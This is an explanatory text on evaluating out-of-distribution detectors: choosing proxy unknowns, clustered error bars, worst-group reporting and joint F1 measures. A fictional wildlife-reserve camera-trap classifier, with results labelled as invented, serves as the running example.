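If the number of possible inputs is finite, a very simple detector works by accepting only inputs that appeared in its training data. It never accepts an unknown input, and with enough data it accepts almost every known one. But there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so with any realistic amount of data this detector would reject nearly every new photograph of a dog.

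A developer who knew both the distribution of the unknowns and their share could calculate the best rule directly, even with some overlap.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, weaken the guarantee instead. The strict version requires one amount of training data to be enough for every permitted case. Their version lets the amount vary by case, and they show that this makes several problems solvable that are impossible under the strict version. However, a developer who doesn't know which case applies may not know whether the available data are enough.

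## How should a set of proxies be chosen and reported?

No detector is guaranteed to catch every possible unknown, so a developer has to argue that results on particular proxies apply to a particular use. In this invented example, a team at an African wildlife reserve has a classifier of 40 animal species for its camera traps, which take a picture when something moves in front of them. The team's decisions and results are also fictional.

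According to *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025), existing camera-trap classifiers can't identify species that were missing from their training data. This includes SpeciesNet, which was trained on more than 60 million images to recognize about 2,000 species.

### Writing down the claim and listing the unknowns

The team first writes down the claim it hopes to publish: "At a threshold that accepts 95% of images of the 40 listed species, the system accepts at most 25% of images in each group of unknowns that our cameras are likely to record." Writing the claim before the test prevents the team from adjusting the groups or the limit to suit the results.

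It also forces the team to decide what counts as an error. An infrared night photograph of a listed species shows a known class with a changed appearance, so the system should accept it, and the team includes night images among the known inputs.

Next, the team lists what else could trigger the cameras. It asks the rangers and looks through a month of unsorted images, because a list made from memory could leave out dull cases such as moving grass. The images also show roughly how common each kind of unknown is, which the team will need to know if it wants to estimate an overall error rate.

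### Choosing and checking the images

The team chooses proxies at several distances from the listed species.

| Group | Where the images come from | Contents | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relatives of listed species | The reserve's cameras | 20 species, 50 images each | 1,000 |
| Other wild species | Other reserves | 50 species, 100 images each | 5,000 |
| Livestock | The reserve's cameras | 100 visits, 10 images each | 1,000 |
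| People | The reserve's cameras | 100 visits, 10 images each | 1,000 |
| Empty or damaged frames | The reserve's cameras | 40 cameras, 50 images each | 2,000 |

Images from the reserve's own cameras share the backgrounds and picture quality of the known images, so a detector can't reject them just for coming from somewhere else. But the reserve's archive contains only species that have already visited. Images from the other reserves add more species but also unfamiliar backgrounds. To see how much those backgrounds affect the results, the team also collects images of listed species from those other reserves.

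Two people then check every proxy image for listed species and name what it shows. For example, they would remove a photo of a cow with a zebra behind it, because zebras are on the list. They also search for copies of known images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), an audit of OOD detectors, found a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet validation image in a traditional test suite that labels all its unknowns far-OOD.

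If the checkers can't agree on an image even after consulting a third person, they leave it out, because doubtful images are poor evidence of novelty. When Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed 2,123 images that earlier annotators had marked "uncertain", they could confirm only 21% as unknown. 36% contained a known object, and 43% remained ambiguous.

Leaving out doubtful images makes the test cleaner than the real stream of images, because the cameras will keep producing blurred night shots. The team therefore reports how many images it removed and how often the system accepted them.

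### Tuning the detector and setting the threshold

The team tunes its detector on images from another reserve, with no species or cameras in common with the test, so that the test datasets stay separate as in the three-dataset protocol. The same rule applies to other choices, such as which saved version of a network to keep, which Zhang and colleagues make using their separate validation images. If the team used its test results to make that choice, it would be tuning on the test.

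It then sets the threshold using only known images held out of training, 50 from each of 40 cameras. It picks the value that 95% of their 2,000 scores exceed. Rozumnyi and colleagues set their threshold the same way, at the 5th percentile of 48,365 ImageNet scores. Adding harder unknowns to the test can't change such a threshold, so the groups remain comparable.

### How precise are the results?

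The system either accepts or rejects each unknown image, so FPR is an average of $n$ yes-or-no outcomes. If the images are independent and the true acceptance rate is $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \leq \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

The limit on the right is reached when $p$ is 50%, the least certain case. For the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k, this limit is 1.95 percentage points.

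Rozumnyi and colleagues checked this by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 older test sets. For all eight classifiers they tried, the average over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the result on the full set. EVA02-L's results on Places had a standard deviation of 1.68 points, close to the 1.64 that the formula predicts after a correction for the dataset's limited size.

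These draws show that a few hundred images are enough to estimate the acceptance rate on a given dataset. Because every subset came from the same classes, the draws don't show how much the rate would change if the dataset's makers had picked different ones.

A system tends to accept or reject images of the same class together. If it mistakes one side-striped jackal for the listed black-backed jackal, it will probably do the same with the next. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of total variation that comes from differences between classes. If a system accepts half of all unknown images, a correlation of 0.2 means that the acceptance rates of individual classes have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

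*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, which Leslie Kish published in 1965. With $B$ images in each class, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho\,(B - 1)$$

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. For the 50 other wild species, with 100 images each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 20.8. The 5,000 images are therefore only as informative as about 240 independent ones, and the upper limit on the standard error rises from 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points.

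Taking more photographs of the same species would barely help. With 500 images of each species, the team would have 25,000 images but only as much information as 248 independent images would give. Collecting ten images of each of 500 species would keep the total at the original 5,000 but give as much information as almost 1,800 independent images.

Clustering also affects how the published test sets compare. Fi-ImageNet-1k has 655 images in 522 classes, so clustering hardly affects it. NINCO has 5,879 images in only 64 classes. If the correlation were 0.2 in both, Fi-ImageNet-1k would be as informative as about 620 independent images, and NINCO as informative as about 310. Nobody has established that 0.2 is right for either set, and the formula is only approximate when classes differ in size.

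Clustering can be much stronger than this. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. The correlation within a rule averaged about 0.9, which cut the effective number of questions to about 130. The margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 points, too wide to separate three leading models whose scores lay within one point of each other.

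A team doesn't have to guess $\rho$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that uses the outcomes directly. Count each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0, subtract the overall average from every outcome, and add up these differences within each class $c$ to get a total $D_c$. The clustered standard error is then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

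Suppose a system accepts both images of one class and rejects both images of another. The ordinary standard error of the acceptance rate for the four images is 0.25. The deviations from the mean rate add up to 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, so the standard error clustered by class is $\sqrt{2}/4$, or about 0.35. This is the same as the standard error for two independent images, so each class counts as one observation.

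Another option is the hierarchical bootstrap, which *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) describes for experiments with similarly grouped measurements. The team draws classes at random with replacement, draws images within each class, recomputes the result and repeats this many times. The spread of the recomputed results is an estimate of the uncertainty in the original result. This also works for AUROC, but neither method is reliable with only a few classes.

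The right unit to cluster by depends on the claim. If cattle, goats and donkeys are the only livestock near the reserve, the team isn't trying to generalise to other species, so visits are a better unit than species. For empty frames, the natural unit is the camera.

The threshold has sampling error too. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that this error depends on how strongly images in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the threshold, and that using the correlation between their scores instead can give the wrong answer. In its experiment with documents, 1,000 clustered rows gave as much information as about 217 independent ones for a threshold at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile. For the reserve, if falling above or below the threshold had a correlation of 0.1 among images from the same camera, the standard error of the 95% acceptance rate would be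 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.5. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to 97%.

Published error bars often don't show how much a result would change with a different choice of unknown classes. The "±" figures in OpenOOD v1.5, for example, come from three training runs, so they show only how much the results change when researchers retrain the network.

### Average, worst group or severity level?

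The reserve's results are below. The margins are for 95% confidence and assume a correlation of 0.2 within each species, visit or camera.

| Group | Share accepted (FPR@95) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Close relatives | 55% | ±10 points |
| Livestock | 31% | ±5 points |
| Other wild species | 24% | ±5 points |
| People | 6% | ±2 points |
| Empty or damaged frames | 4% | ±3 points |

The average of the five groups is 24%, and the average over all 10,000 images is 22%. Either figure would suggest the system meets the 25% limit, although two groups clearly exceed it. The average over all images is lower partly because the team happened to collect 2,000 empty or damaged frames.

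Zhang and colleagues compare about 40 methods and keep their main table readable by averaging AUROC over the near and far groups. They give the results for individual datasets in an online sheet. Tajwar and colleagues instead print the result for every pair of known and unknown datasets, which shows more detail but doesn't give readers a simple ranking.

An average can also hide large differences that cancel out. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared a list of WordNet negative labels for vision-language models with the same list plus labels from GPT-5.4. Over 13 older datasets, the average FPR@95 was 47.2% with WordNet labels alone and 46.8% with the added labels. But the added labels lowered FPR@95 from 66.3% to 53.6% on ImageNet-OOD and raised it from 47.7% to 63.1% on Places.

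Reporting the result for the worst group reveals failures that a mean can hide. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* reports both the mean and the worst result over many domains, where lower is better. Mahalanobis had the lowest mean, but its worst result was 96, on ImageNet. NegLabel, the original negative-label method, had the lowest worst result of any method. A developer who can't predict the mix of unknowns, or for whom a single bad failure would be very harmful, would have reason to prefer NegLabel.

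However, the worst result may depend on one small or faulty dataset. The audit left a texture dataset out of both summaries because its supposed unknowns included textures from that same dataset. Chance also makes the worst result look worse. If ten groups all had a true acceptance rate of 20% and a standard error of 3 points, the highest measured rate would be almost 25% on average. Testing more groups tends to increase this effect, which would penalise a team for being thorough.

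The worst group's result also doesn't show how the detector handles the worst possible input. In the reserve's test, the system accepted 46 of the 50 images of side-striped jackals, or 92%. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) develops a stricter approach, which searches a defined set for the inputs that the detector handles worst. Earlier tests of this kind usually searched among tiny pixel changes to an unknown image, a set that is too small to cover the unknowns, according to the paper. A worst-case search can reveal weaknesses that no collected photograph would, but its result gives little information about how often the reserve's cameras will record such an image.

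Galil and colleagues report results by severity level, which falls between these approaches. A full curve across the levels shows where a system begins to fail, but the levels are percentiles of ImageNet-21k classes, not of the images a camera records.

The reserve has too few species for eleven levels of 1,000 classes. It could sort its 70 unlisted species into easy, medium and hard groups using half the images of each, and report results on the other half. That would show whether a few lookalikes cause most of the errors, but another reserve's "hard" group would contain different species.

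For the reserve, the most useful report gives results for all five groups, points out the worst one, and includes the control images of listed species photographed at other reserves. The system rejected 20% of these control images, compared with about 5% of images of listed species from the reserve's own cameras. Unfamiliar backgrounds therefore probably account for some of the rejections of other wild species, and the system might accept more than 24% of those species at the reserve's own cameras.

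The team might now add the side-striped jackal to the classifier's list or raise the threshold. Either would be sensible, but the team would then have used this test to design the system and would need new proxies to evaluate the next version.

### Should misclassified known animals count too?

A ranger who receives a wrong label may not care whether the animal's species was missing from the classifier's list or the classifier confused two listed species. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes measures that count both kinds of error. Its system scores whether the input is known and whether its label is correct, and accepts an image only if both scores pass their thresholds.

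Precision is the share of accepted images that are known and correctly labelled. Recall is the share of all known images that the system accepts and labels correctly. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the cameras record 1,000 images of listed species and 500 images of anything else. The system accepts 900 of the listed-species images and labels 850 of those correctly. It also accepts 100 of the other images. Precision and recall are both 85%, so F1 is also 85%.

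The first joint measure, DS-F1, is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds can reach. The second, DS-AURC, is based on the share of accepted images that are errors of either kind. It is the average of the lowest such share at each acceptance rate for known images, so lower is better.

When separate tests rank two classifiers differently, joint measures can help choose between them. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-100 network normally and another with CutMix. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at rejecting MNIST digits, but worse at detecting its own mistakes. The normally trained network scored better on both joint measures.

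One weakness of F1 as a headline result is that it depends on how many unknowns the test contains. If the cameras recorded 5,000 unknowns instead of 500 and the system still accepted 20% of them, F1 would fall from 85% to 59%. For the softmax score on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues report an F1 of 67.4% with near unknowns and 57.0% with far ones. Some of that difference may come from the number of images in each group.

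The other weakness is that both measures use the best thresholds for the test itself, which a deployed system can't know. Two thresholds chosen this way can never do worse than one, because one of them can be set low enough to have no effect. In Li and colleagues' experiment with MNIST digits as the unknowns, the two-score system had an F1 of 31.9% with thresholds chosen on the digits, but 26.0% with thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10 as the unknown dataset. With the CIFAR-10 thresholds, it still beat the better single score by 1.1 points, so some of the benefit carried over.

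The reserve can avoid both problems by calculating F1 at its fixed threshold and with the mix of images from its month of unsorted data. It would still need separate results for each group, since F1 alone can't show whether lookalike species or ordinary misclassification caused the errors.

### What the team can and can't write

| Sentence | Do the invented results support it? |
|---|---|
| "At a threshold set to accept 95% of listed species, the system accepted 55% of images of 20 unlisted relatives at our cameras (95% interval: 45% to 65%)." | Yes. It names the threshold, the unknowns, the source and the uncertainty. |
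| "The system exceeded our 25% limit for close relatives and livestock." | Yes. Both intervals lie entirely above 25%. |
| "The system met our limit for people and for empty or damaged frames." | Yes, for the kinds of visit and frame in the test. |
| "The system accepts fewer than 25% of other wild species at our cameras." | No. The interval runs from about 19% to 29%, and the images came from other reserves. |
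| "The system rejects 78% of unknown animals." | No. That figure depends on the team's mix of images, which includes people and empty frames. |
| "Even in the worst case, the system accepts only 55% of unknowns." | No. It accepted 92% of side-striped jackals, and an untested species could be worse. |
| "An image that the system accepts almost certainly shows a listed species." | No. That also depends on how common unknowns are at the cameras. |
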